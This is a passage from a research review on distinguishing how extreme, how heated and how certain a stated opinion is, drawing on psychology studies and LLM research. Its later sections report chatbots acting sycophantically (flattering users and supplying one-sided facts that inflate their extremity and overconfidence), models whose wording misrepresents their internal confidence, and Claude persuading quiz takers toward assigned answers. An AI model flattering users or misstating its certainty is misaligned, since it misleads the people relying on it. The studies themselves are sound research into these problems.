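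The mismatch arises partly because people direct their feelings at something other than the target. A tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is against Donald Trump without mentioning him. But the mismatch can remain even when the feeling is about the target, as in Burnham's example of someone excited to see Trump leave the White House.

### Valence and arousal

Sentiment labels record whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant but not how strong it is, so mild regret and fury both count as negative. Psychologists therefore often describe emotion on two scales, valence (from negative to positive) and arousal (from calm to excited). Arousal is closer to rhetorical intensity.

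*DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied both scales to stance. Its datasets contain 7,365 texts on politics or environmental protection in English, German, Chinese, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili. Five native speakers scored the opinion about each thing under discussion from 1 to 9 for valence (how positive or negative the opinion is) and for arousal, which gave 11,746 scored opinions. The distance of a valence score from the midpoint resembles Bowers's deviation from neutrality. Because arousal is scored separately, we might hope to see how closely Bowers's two ingredients are related.

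In all five languages, arousal tended to be lowest near neutral valence and higher towards both ends, forming a rough U shape. The English texts averaged 4.87 for neutral opinions, 6.85 for positive ones and 6.48 for negative ones. In Chinese the curve was almost flat, at 5.24, 5.53 and 5.38. Outside the Chinese texts, these figures suggest that extreme opinions come in heated language, but the annotation instructions partly built in the U shape. They told annotators that charged opinions typically have higher arousal and neutral ones lower, and that they should avoid "implausible combinations" of the two scores. This gave annotators a reason to raise the arousal score of, for example, a calm demand to abolish an institution.

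In one published example, a German text argues that the domestic intelligence service is not a solution and should be dissolved. The text has no exclamation mark, insult or metaphor, yet its average arousal score was 7.20, well above the German average of 6.49 for negative opinions. The annotators may have sensed anger in it, or they may have scored the demand itself rather than its wording.

Arousal is also hard to judge consistently. Becker and colleagues report that annotators' ratings generally differed more from the group average on arousal than on valence, as in earlier research. The gap was clear in English, German and Nigerian Pidgin, but the two scales were about equally reliable in Chinese and Swahili. Experimenters will therefore often need more raters to measure tone than to measure direction. Raters also need instructions that let them score an extreme demand as calm.

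## Epistemic certainty: how confidently a claim is held and expressed

Suppose two residents both rate a weekend street closure 5 out of 7. One has read the traffic studies, and the other has thought about the closure for a minute. Their positions are equally extreme, but they probably aren't equally certain. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes certainty as a second judgment about the evaluation ("Is my evaluation correct?").

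One experiment in the review shows that certainty can change while position stays the same. In 2002 Tormala and Petty asked people to argue against a message. Everyone read the same text, but some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. Neither group moved towards the message, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their own view afterwards, a change that a measure of opinion alone would have missed.

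How confidently someone holds a claim is harder to measure than how extreme their position is because, according to the review, there is no objective measure of confidence. Researchers have to ask people how sure they are and trust the answer.

### Clarity and correctness

The question "How certain are you of your opinion?" can mean two things. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, distinguished clarity, the sense that one knows what one's attitude is, from correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. A resident who has spoken for the weekend closure at every council meeting may know exactly what she wants and still wonder whether it is good policy. But it is hard to be sure that a view is right without knowing what the view is, so we might expect clarity and correctness to be correlated.

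Petrocelli and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether clarity and correctness are separate. The first used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and supported treating the two as separate. In the second, people expressed an attitude repeatedly, which affected clarity. In the third, people were told how many others shared their attitude, which affected correctness. In an example of this kind of feedback from the 2014 review, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy and were then told that most students agreed with them or that few did. Those in the majority felt more certain. In the fourth experiment, clarity and correctness each independently made people more resistant to an opposing message.

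The second and third experiments are the most persuasive evidence for the distinction because they show that repetition and agreement affect different kinds of certainty, which question wording alone would not explain. Later research has found other differences. *Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) found in three studies that people who saw an attitude as based on important values had more clarity about it but no stronger sense that it was correct. *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* reports that correctness, but not clarity, predicted how readily people sent competitive messages in a conflict. Someone who feels sure of being right may therefore also write more aggressively, which would raise the rhetorical intensity of the text along with its certainty.

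Epistemic certainty, as we have defined it, corresponds to a writer's confidence that a position is correct. This differs from how settled the writer's own view is, and a text can express either. "I am firmly in favour of closing some central streets" shows that the writer's mind is made up, while "there is no doubt that cities should close some central streets" shows that the writer thinks the policy is right. An experimenter who wants to vary epistemic certainty needs sentences of the second type at every level of certainty.

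### When certainty makes an attitude easier to change

People who are more certain of an attitude are usually harder to persuade and more likely to act on it. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than being simply more of the same position. Certainty should therefore make a one-sided attitude, which tends to resist persuasion, even harder to change. But it should make an ambivalent attitude, which combines positive and negative reactions and tends to give way, easier to change.

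*An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) reports three experiments that tested this idea. In the first, participants read either consistent or mixed information about a person, from a source with high or low credibility. Mixed information made them more ambivalent, and a credible source made them more certain. They then read a persuasive message about the person. Participants who were more certain changed their opinion less if their attitude was one-sided, but more if it was ambivalent. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which used reviews of a department store.

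A credible source might have effects besides raising certainty, such as making people read more carefully, so the third experiment instead used a task that brought feelings of confidence or doubt to mind. Participants again read reviews of a store and then said how likely they were to shop there. Greater certainty brought their intentions closer to their attitudes when those attitudes were one-sided, but weakened the match when the attitudes were ambivalent.

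These results are hard to explain if greater certainty is only a more extreme position, because the same increase in certainty had opposite effects on different attitudes. They also show a limit of opinion scales, since a resident who loves the cleaner air but worries about the shops may choose the same midpoint as one with no strong feelings either way. If both became more certain of their views, the amplification hypothesis would predict different effects on how easily they could be persuaded.

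### From the writer's mind to the page

Writers often fail to convey how certain they are. In research presented alongside Tormala and Clarkson's, Derek Rucker and David Dubois gave people a positive or negative message about a hotel from a source who expressed high or low certainty. Each reader then wrote a message for the next person in a chain of four. The messages stayed about as favourable or unfavourable as they began, but expressions of certainty and uncertainty faded along the chain.

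Rucker and Dubois suggested that people think of their opinion more readily than of how sure they are. In a second experiment, writers who first did a crossword containing words about certainty and uncertainty were more likely to pass on their certainty. In a third, about a toothpaste, readers picked up the writer's certainty more reliably when they saw the writer's numerical rating of it. Ordinary reviews don't include a certainty rating, so readers may wrongly assume that a writer who doesn't mention certainty is confident.

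Writers who want to convey how certain they are can use probability words such as "likely", "probably" and "the odds are about even". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* summarises research showing that people tend to prefer words to numbers for expressing uncertainty, and that they translate the same phrase into different numbers depending on the context and their expertise. Across a population, however, the translations are fairly consistent. An experimenter can therefore expect "almost certain" to convey more confidence than "likely" on average, even if a few readers disagree.

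Writers can also show how confident they are without naming a probability, by using hedges such as "I think" or boosters such as "clearly". A flat statement, such as "Cities should close some central streets to cars at weekends", has neither. Readers are likely to take it as a confident claim, because the writer could have added "probably" and didn't.

Adding a booster to a flat statement may therefore do little. It can even suggest doubt, since "the shop is definitely open" sounds like a reply to someone who thought it might be closed. Replacing "probably" with "there is no doubt that", as in the car example, removes a hedge and adds a booster in one step. If readers react to the change, the experimenter can't tell whether they disliked the hedge or liked the booster, but including the flat statement as a third version would help.

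### Powerful and powerless style

Research on courtroom speech gives another reason to be careful with boosters. William O'Barr studied court transcripts and in 1982 described a "powerless" style that he associated with speakers of lower social status. It included hedges, hesitations and tag questions such as "isn't it?", but also intensifiers, as in "He really did." "Powerful" speech lacked these features. Later researchers have mostly left intensifiers out, because hedges, hesitations and tag questions proved the strongest signs of powerless speech.

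Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, asked how such a style might affect persuasion. They drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory which holds that people weigh a message's arguments when they have the ability and motivation to do so, and otherwise rely on simple cues. A style could then play four roles:

- As an argument, it gives readers a relevant reason to accept or reject the claim.
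- As a cue, it lets them judge the claim without examining the arguments ("he sounds unsure, so he must be wrong").
- As a bias, it colours their assessment of the arguments.
- As a distraction, it draws their attention away from the arguments.

The experimenters gave 118 business students a written testimonial for an imaginary computer scanner. The strong version promised scans in 5 to 10 seconds and a five-year warranty, among other advantages, while the weak version offered scans in 5 to 10 minutes and a 30-day warranty. Each also came in a powerless style, with 12 hedges, 6 tag questions, 18 phrases such as "you know" and 12 sounds such as "um", or roughly one marker for every dozen words. Participants had either five minutes or 20 seconds to read the text. The table shows their average attitudes to the scanner on a scale from 1 to 7.

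| Reading time | Arguments | Powerful style | Powerless style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Strong | 5.68 | 4.42 |
| 5 minutes | Weak | 3.70 | 3.04 |
| 20 seconds | Strong | 5.13 | 4.05 |
| 20 seconds | Weak | 3.63 | 3.44 |

Powerless style lowered attitudes overall, from 4.50 to 3.74. Participants also listed the thoughts they had while reading, which helped Sparks and Areni distinguish between the possible roles. When participants had only 20 seconds to read, powerless style made their thoughts about the speaker more negative but had no clear effect on their thoughts about the arguments. The negative thoughts about the speaker statistically accounted for the lower attitudes, which fits the role of a cue.

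Given five minutes, readers of the powerful version listed an average of 3.5 thoughts about the arguments and 0.7 about the speaker. Readers of the powerless version listed 1.4 and 2.9. They seem to have been thinking about the speaker instead of the scanner, which is good evidence that they were distracted. Argument quality also had less effect on their thoughts about the arguments, but not significantly less effect on their attitudes, so the distraction may not have changed what they concluded.

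The evidence for bias was weaker. Sparks and Areni expected powerless style to make thoughts about the arguments more negative when people had time to read, but it did not. They suggested that distraction may have hidden the bias, since people who barely think about the arguments have few thoughts to bias. They did not test whether style acts as an argument, but expressed certainty could quite plausibly act as one. If a man who owns the scanner only "guesses" that it works quickly, his doubt is a sensible reason to expect less of it.

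The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from certainty. "I guess" lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, but "um" may only make a transcript tedious to read. To check the manipulation, Sparks and Areni asked participants how timid or assertive, powerless or powerful, and weak or strong the language was, but none of these questions measures certainty alone. The instructions also asked participants to judge whether the testimonial would suit an advertisement. Sparks and Areni acknowledge that this encouraged participants to think about the speaker.

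### What a language model reports and how it sounds

Researchers have tried to compare the certainty a language model expresses with some measure of its internal certainty. In an early example, *Epistemic Integrity* (2024), GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true and explained its verdicts. The researchers estimated its internal certainty by asking it for an uncertainty score and rescaling the score to match its accuracy on other statements. This "internal" measure therefore relied on what the model wrote rather than a reading of its internal state. They measured assertiveness with a version of GPT-4o trained to predict human ratings. The correlation between internal certainty and predicted assertiveness was 0.064, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

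467 Americans also rated how assertive the explanations were. The correlation between the model's internal certainty and these ratings was 0.188, which is still weak but unlikely to be due to chance. People's perceptions of assertiveness were therefore more closely related to the model's certainty than the figure of 0.064 suggests.

Part of the mismatch came from the design. GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation twice, once to be less assertive and once to be more assertive, and the researchers pooled all three versions. Rewriting an explanation changes how sure it sounds but not how certain GPT-4 was of its verdict, so pooling the versions weakens any correlation between the two. For the original explanations alone, GPT-4's certainty had a correlation of 0.154 with predicted assertiveness and 0.218 with human ratings, although these estimates are less precise because they come from fewer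 texts. A separate comparison on the dataset of political statements gave a rank correlation of 0.3.

Both measures are also questionable. Among the published examples, a statement that Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" negotiating down the national debt received an assertiveness score of 0.0, while a list of reasons why a hospital cost is hard to establish received 0.68. An appendix describes the certainty score as the probability that a statement is true. If the researchers used that score in the correlations, 0.03 would mean near-certainty that the statement was false, but they would have treated it as high uncertainty. The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's wording was a poor guide to its certainty, but 0.064 is not a reliable estimate of how poor.

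### Faithful confidence in reasoning models

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. It compared the certainty expressed at each step with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first combined the model's internal representations with the probabilities of the words it wrote. The second measured how sharply the model favoured some next words over others. The third came from restarting the model ten times from the same point and counting how often it continued in a way consistent with the original step.

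A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how decisive each step sounded. The researchers then calculated the step's faithfulness as

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is decisiveness and C is internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. If a step scores 0.69 for decisiveness and 0.90 for confidence, its faithfulness is 0.79. For the two models tested most fully, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, overall faithfulness averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and the measure of confidence.

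These scores measure how close D and C are, so they can be high even when the two do not rise and fall together. Suppose a model always speaks with a decisiveness of 0.75 while its confidence varies evenly between 0.65 and 0.85. Its average faithfulness would be 0.95, although readers could learn nothing about its confidence from its wording. Rank correlations are more informative here. Across whole reasoning traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with the next-word measure but only 0.10 with the restarts.

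The gap between these figures makes it hard to tell how well the models express their confidence. Gani and colleagues note that the next-word measure follows the surface form of the text. A model can be confident about how to phrase a sentence but unsure whether it is true, so the 0.63 may partly reflect a link between two features of the wording. The restarts come closer to measuring whether the model would make the same point again, but a model can repeat a mistake consistently.

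The clearest evidence that expressed and internal certainty can differ comes from comparing models before and after training on long examples of reasoning. After this training, the models' answers contained more hesitation and self-questioning. On graduate-level questions, a Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly on both measures used in the comparison. A Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence stayed high on both measures. Telling models to express their uncertainty faithfully improved accuracy but left average faithfulness almost unchanged.

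Two of the three measures require access to a model's internal workings, so the study used openly available models, mostly small ones. Larger commercial models may behave differently. Still, the results give a stronger reason than the 2024 study does to treat a model's cautious wording as a style that training can change independently.

### What the assertiveness score includes

Gani and colleagues' findings depend on the decisiveness score. The scoring instructions use the familiar "strongly and confidently" definition of assertiveness, which mixes certainty with intensity. The human coders for *Epistemic Integrity* used almost the same definition. The decisiveness instructions also include scored example statements, some of which appear below.

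| Example | Score | How it conveys certainty or intensity |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 100." | 1.0 | Flat statement, calm |
| "HORRENDOUSLY poor cost / benefit ratio" (from a longer complaint) | 0.779 | Mostly flat statements, heated |
| "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France." | 0.689 | Hedged, calm |
| "likely to play key roles" (from a scientific claim) | 0.267 | Hedged, calm |
| "not enough information" | 1.0 | Declines to answer |

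The complaint about climate policy scores higher than the sentence about Joris Delle, but we can't tell whether the capital letters contributed. The complaint also makes several unhedged claims, which would raise its score even without the capitals. To find out, we would need a score for the same complaint in calm language. The complaint scores lower than "The answer is 100", so heated language evidently doesn't guarantee a top score.

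Some examples are also hard to reconcile with the instructions. The judge is supposed to treat "likely" as more assertive than "probable", yet the "likely" example scores far below the "probably" one. In another example, there is "little chance" that anyone other than a Peruvian novelist directed a film. This expresses considerable confidence that he did, but the score is 0.129, apparently because of the words "little chance".

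The researchers checked the judge against human ratings. On short factual answers that differed in hedging, its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.884, so it can recognise differences in certainty when little else varies. For longer texts, they used the human ratings from *Epistemic Integrity*. Those raters had received the same definition as the judge, so agreement with them cannot show that the judge separates certainty from intensity. If the raters scored angry texts higher for speaking "strongly", a judge that did the same would agree with them more closely.

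This probably matters little for mathematical reasoning, where models' answers seldom sound angry, but it matters much more for political questions, where emotion and certainty can both vary. The instructions also give the maximum score to any answer that "punts the question", which is why "not enough information" scores 1.0. An AI system that declined to take a side on banning cars could therefore score as more assertive than one that said cities should "probably" close a few streets.

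## How far the three dimensions can be separated

Some of the overlap between position, intensity and certainty comes from careless measurement, and better questions could remove it. Some also follows from arithmetic or from the way English works, and experimenters have to plan around that. A simple mathematical model of a belief shows how arithmetic produces overlap.

### A belief as a distribution

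The street-hours scale runs from 0, no restrictions on private cars, to 1, a complete ban. A planner may think 0.5 is the share of street-hours most likely to be best to close, 0.4 and 0.6 are each nearly as likely, and 0.9 is unlikely. Her belief about the best policy is a probability distribution over the scale. Its mean is her position, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the probability spreads around the mean, is her uncertainty.

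The beta distribution suits a scale from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b, which we can loosely think of as the amount of evidence for closing more and for closing less. The mean m and standard deviation s are

m = a / (a + b)

s = √( m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1) )

Adding evidence in the same ratio narrows the distribution without moving its mean. The table gives four beliefs about the best policy.

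| Belief | Position (mean) | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.22 | A resident who has thought about it for a minute |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.05 | A planner who has compared many cities |
| Beta(1.8, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.17 | A newcomer attracted by the idea of a ban |
| Beta(45, 5) | 0.9 | 0.04 | A campaigner who has read all the studies |

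The resident and the planner share a position but differ in certainty, as do the newcomer and the campaigner. For a question of degree like this one, position extremity and held certainty are clearly separate properties.

Rhetorical intensity doesn't appear in the model. The planner could explain her belief in a dry memo or a furious speech without changing a or b. The model therefore doesn't limit how intensity combines with extremity and certainty, although habits of speech do.

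The mean can be a poor summary of a position. Someone who thinks that half measures never work might assign a probability of 0.5 each to a complete ban and to no restrictions. The mean is then 0.5, or half the street-hours closed, which this person would never recommend. A participant asked for "the best policy" may name the one they find most likely to be right, which can be far from the mean.

### The ends of the scale

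Near 0 and 1, position starts to dictate certainty. Let x be the best policy. Because x lies between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so the average of x² is at most m. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average of x² minus m². Therefore

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, but its maximum falls to 0.3 at a mean of 0.9, about 0.1 at 0.99, and zero at 1. A person whose position is exactly 1 has to be certain, because any probability on a milder policy would pull the mean below 1. Certainty does not require an extreme position, since someone can be certain of any policy on the scale.

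Extremity and certainty are already hard to separate in the newcomer's belief. Beta(1.8, 0.2) has to be very lopsided to have a mean of 0.9 and still be fairly uncertain. It puts a probability of about 0.46 on closing more than 99% of the street-hours and spreads the rest thinly over everything below. Few people who say "about 90%, but I'm not sure" have that distribution in mind.

How closely certainty is tied to position also depends on how we measure certainty. The newcomer is more certain than the resident if we use the standard deviation (0.17 against 0.22, where smaller means more certain), but less certain if we use the amount of evidence, a + b (2 against 4). The amount of evidence can take any positive value at any mean except the two endpoints, so it stays separate from position almost everywhere. It is unclear which measure participants report when asked "How sure are you?"

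The constraint is looser on a scale with no upper limit. Asked how many euros drivers should pay to enter the centre, a person can favour 50 with a standard deviation of 5 or of 40. The constraint returns when a researcher records the answer on a seven-point scale.

### Yes-or-no questions

Some propositions have no degrees, such as "traffic will fall next month". A person's belief in such a proposition is a single number, called a credence, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). If we measure extremity as the distance from 0.5, a credence of 0.95 is both more extreme and more certain than one of 0.6. Extremity and certainty cannot be separated here because both depend on the same number, so replacing "probably" with "certainly" in an answer to a yes-or-no question increases both.

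The car sentences in the first section avoid this problem because they concern policies of different sizes, and a writer can be more or less confident about each. Confidence in factual claims can vary less freely, because a claim can never be more probable than a weaker claim it entails.

Philosophers have looked for a second dimension in how stable a credence is when new evidence arrives, which Brian Skyrms called resilience. Suppose two people both give a probability of 0.5 that traffic will fall next month. The first has a vague idea of how often traffic falls from one month to the next, which we can model as Beta(2, 2), and the second has a precise one, Beta(50, 50). If traffic then falls three months in a row, the first person's credence that it will fall the following month rises to 5/7, or about 0.71, while the second person's much more resilient credence rises only to 53/103, or about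 0.51.

Resilience is a real difference between the two, and writers can express it, as in "It's about even, and another month of counts won't change that." It restores a second dimension in the middle of the scale, but the same limit as before applies near the ends. People who revise their credences by the rules of probability must expect their future credence to equal their present one on average. That future credence also lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the present credence. Someone at 0.99 can therefore expect only small changes, and someone at 1 can expect none.

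It is also unclear whether resilience is what people mean by certainty. A gambler who has studied a fair coin is sure that the chance of heads is one half but doesn't know how the next toss will land. The gambler could truthfully answer the question "How certain are you?" with either "completely" or "not at all". Words such as "probably" mostly convey the credence, so an experimenter who wants to vary resilience has to add a sentence about the evidence.

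### Are extremity and certainty one kind of attitude strength?

Even where people could combine any position with any level of certainty, they may not do so in practice. Psychologists have debated this in research on attitude strength, or how durable an attitude is and how much it affects thought and behaviour. Strong attitudes tend to be more extreme, more certain, more important to the person and better informed. *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) describes a long dispute over whether these features reflect one or two underlying constructs or are all distinct.

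Both sides relied on factor analysis. In 1998 Visser measured several features of people's attitudes to capital punishment and abortion, and an exploratory analysis sorted the features into two groups, or factors. The table shows how closely four of the features were related to each factor, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

| Feature | Capital punishment, factor 1 | Capital punishment, factor 2 | Abortion, factor 1 | Abortion, factor 2 |
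|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Certainty | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Extremity | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Certainty and extremity both load on the second factor. If the two factors are uncorrelated, we can estimate the correlation between certainty and extremity by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. This gives 0.46 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.83, or about 0.65, for capital punishment and about 0.68 for abortion. Extremity would then account for less than half of the variation in certainty. These estimates are rough because the factors only approximate the original correlations.

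Visser then tested the same correlations with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a model specified in advance fits the data. One model treated importance and knowledge as signs of a single construct. If that were right, and all the questions were equally reliable, a question about importance would correlate as closely with a question about knowledge as with another question about importance. This model fitted badly, with an error score of 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, where 0.06 or less is acceptable. A model with two separate constructs scored 0.03 and 0.06. In 1993, Krosnick and colleagues had similarly found that models that kept the features distinct fitted better than models that merged them.

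By the same rough calculation, importance and knowledge had a correlation of about 0.74 for capital punishment and 0.66 for abortion. They were about as closely related as certainty and extremity, yet they failed the test for being one construct. This suggests that certainty and extremity may also be separate constructs, but it doesn't test them directly.

Eaton and colleagues concluded that more factor analysis was unlikely to settle the dispute, because the same correlations could support either side. Exploratory factor analysis finds features that tend to go together, while confirmatory factor analysis can show that those features are not identical. Both can be true when the correlation is 0.65. Neither method shows whether something could change one feature without changing the other, as a diet changes weight but not height even though the two are correlated.

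One proposal is to look at what causes each feature and what each one leads to. Visser and colleagues did this in 2003 for certainty and importance. People who were more certain of their view on a policy were less likely to accept any candidate other than their own, but how important the policy was to them made no difference. Both features were associated with intending to vote, but only importance predicted who voted. These findings come from comparing people, not from an experiment, so some other trait may explain them.

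Experiments give stronger evidence that certainty can be separated from position. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review by Petty and colleagues, describes an experiment by Barden and Petty in which students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz on them. The experimenters made the quiz either very easy or very hard, and told the students that their score showed how much they had thought about the arguments. The quiz did not change students' attitudes to the policy, but those who believed they had thought more were more certain of their attitude and more willing to act on it.

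The review found no agreed way of grouping the features and supported the view, already common in 1995, that they are best treated as distinct. It also describes situations in which weak attitudes lead to more extreme behaviour, because people whose certainty is threatened may act to restore it. For example, a resident who starts to doubt the case for a car ban might chain himself to a parking meter, and an observer who took this as a sign of certainty would be wrong.

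### When a conversation changes both

Experiments with AI chatbots have measured both extremity and certainty after the same conversation. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Some of the 1,083 participants discussed gun control with unprompted GPT-4o, others with a version told to affirm their view, and others with a version told to question it. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

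*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group and also lowered certainty. The unprompted version did not significantly increase extremity. Because the two ratings rose and fell together, we can't tell from these results whether people became surer because their position had moved, moved because they had become surer, or did both in response to the same information.

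The third experiment favours the last explanation. It compared chatbots that gave facts about the topic with chatbots that only agreed or disagreed. Affirming chatbots left people more extreme than questioning ones did, but only when they gave facts. Rathje and colleagues attribute the changes in both extremity and certainty to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to validation.

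The distribution model shows why one-sided facts would do this. Suppose a person starts with Beta(a = 8, b = 2). Each new fact that supports their side adds 1 to a, and each one that opposes their side adds 1 to b. People don't weigh facts this evenly, but the simplified model is still useful.

| Facts heard | Belief | Position | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.12 |
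| 3 for | Beta(11, 2) | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 against | Beta(8, 5) | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 13 for, 8 against | Beta(21, 10) | 0.68 | 0.08 |

Three supporting facts make the person more extreme and more certain, and three opposing facts do the reverse. In the last row, most of the facts support the person's side, but by a smaller margin than the original belief did, so the person moves towards the middle but becomes more certain.

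Something similar may have happened in a much broader experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market or deciding how much money to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice, either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The standard chatbot was measurably sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, roughly the 13 to 8 ratio in the table. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Participants' confidence that they had made the best choice rose by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks that depended on preferences.

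Here, extremity fell while certainty rose. However, extremity was measured as the gap between two groups, and the average can hide individuals who moved the other way. Confidence in a choice one has just made may also differ from certainty about gun control. Still, the result shows that extremity and certainty do not always rise together when people respond to chatbots, as they did in the gun control experiment.

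Certainty can also rise while the content of a belief hardly changes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another example. A person who guessed "even numbers rising by 2" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Of the participants whose examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

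Their mathematical model explains how a perfectly rational person could fall into this. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first example and d₁ the next. If users pick their guesses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot generates d₁ from whatever guess it hears, then on average

E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in each rule is the same before and after the new example, so users as a group learn nothing. But an individual who keeps offering the same guess keeps seeing examples that fit it, and grows steadily more confident because they mistake those examples for independent evidence.

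### Words that do two jobs

Separating the dimensions in a text is a different problem, because one word can change more than one of them. In a 1982 study of conversations between physicians, Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk divided hedges into two kinds. Approximators, such as "about" and "sort of", change the content of a claim. Shields, such as "I think" and "probably", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. "According to the council" is also a shield, because it makes someone else responsible for the claim.

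The difference between an approximator and a shield can affect whether a claim is correct. Suppose traffic counts show that a closure cut traffic by 18%. "The closure cut traffic by about 20%" was right, but "I think the closure cut traffic by 20%" was a mistaken opinion, though tentatively worded. An experimenter would use an approximator to soften a position and a shield to lower expressed certainty.

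The same word can belong to either kind, depending on where it stands. "Perhaps" makes the number approximate in "cities should close perhaps half of the central streets", but it casts doubt on the whole recommendation in "perhaps cities should close half of the central streets". Even a clear approximator can make a writer seem less certain, because readers may conclude that someone who says "about 20%" doesn't know the exact figure. A program that only counts hedges will add all these uses together.

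The same trouble occurs at the other end of the scale with maximizers, which are words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". Compare three sentences:

- "The centre should be completely free of cars" rules out exceptions, so it changes the position.
- "The centre should definitely be free of cars" raises expressed certainty.
- "The traffic is absolutely unbearable" mainly adds emphasis, since "unbearable" is already as bad as traffic can get.

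These differences matter in research on AI persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who earned money for succeeding, tried to talk them into a particular answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' 59.9%. Analysis of the messages suggested that Claude may have done better because it expressed more conviction.

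Each question had only two answers and the experimenters chose which one to argue for, so Claude could not have outperformed the humans by taking a more extreme position. "Conviction" could still mean certainty, intensity or both. If the evidence for conviction is a count of maximizers, "definitely the first answer" (certainty) and "an absolutely fascinating question" (intensity) would raise the count equally. The experimenters also did not randomize the wording, and Claude's messages may have differed from the humans' in other ways, such as the quality of their arguments.

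### Assertiveness inside a small language model

A language model represents text at each of its layers as long lists of numbers called activations. If certainty and intensity are separate properties, a model that has learned to rate assertiveness might store them separately in its activations, where researchers could look for them. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) tried this in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, using a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is very small for a current model.

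Tsujimura and Tagade first trained the model to predict human assertiveness scores for 645 texts, drawn from the data behind *Epistemic Integrity*. They then looked for the score that best divided the texts into two groups with dissimilar activations. The best division put 620 texts on the low side and 25 on the high side, and it was sharpest in the fifth and sixth of the model's 16 layers. On a two-dimensional map, the 25 high-scoring texts formed two clusters. Tsujimura and Tagade labelled these "emotional" and "logical" with the help of summaries by ChatGPT.

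To test whether the clusters mattered, they calculated a direction in the activations for each one, removed it, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the scores. Removing the emotional direction worsened predictions widely, including for the low-assertive texts, while removing the logical direction mainly worsened predictions for texts in the logical cluster. They concluded that high assertiveness has two separate components.

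That would fit the suspicion that "strongly and confidently" covers two things, but the two components are not the ones we have been trying to separate. Tsujimura and Tagade had expected to find certainty and persuasion. Their logical component was the use of evidence, statistics and facts. It only partly overlapped with expressions of certainty, which had little influence on the model's predictions. A text can cite statistics and still express much doubt. The emotional component is closer to rhetorical intensity, but the study has no counterpart to epistemic certainty.

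Twenty-five texts are also very few for identifying two distinct groups. Such maps can show clusters in small samples even when no real groups exist, and two clusters might reflect topic or length as easily as emotion and logic. The texts came from five collections, including newspaper comments and arguments written by an AI system. The researchers tried to remove traces of the source from the activations, but with so few texts, even small remaining traces could affect the result. They also call the two components orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. In a space with about two thousand dimensions, like this model's, two randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles anyway.

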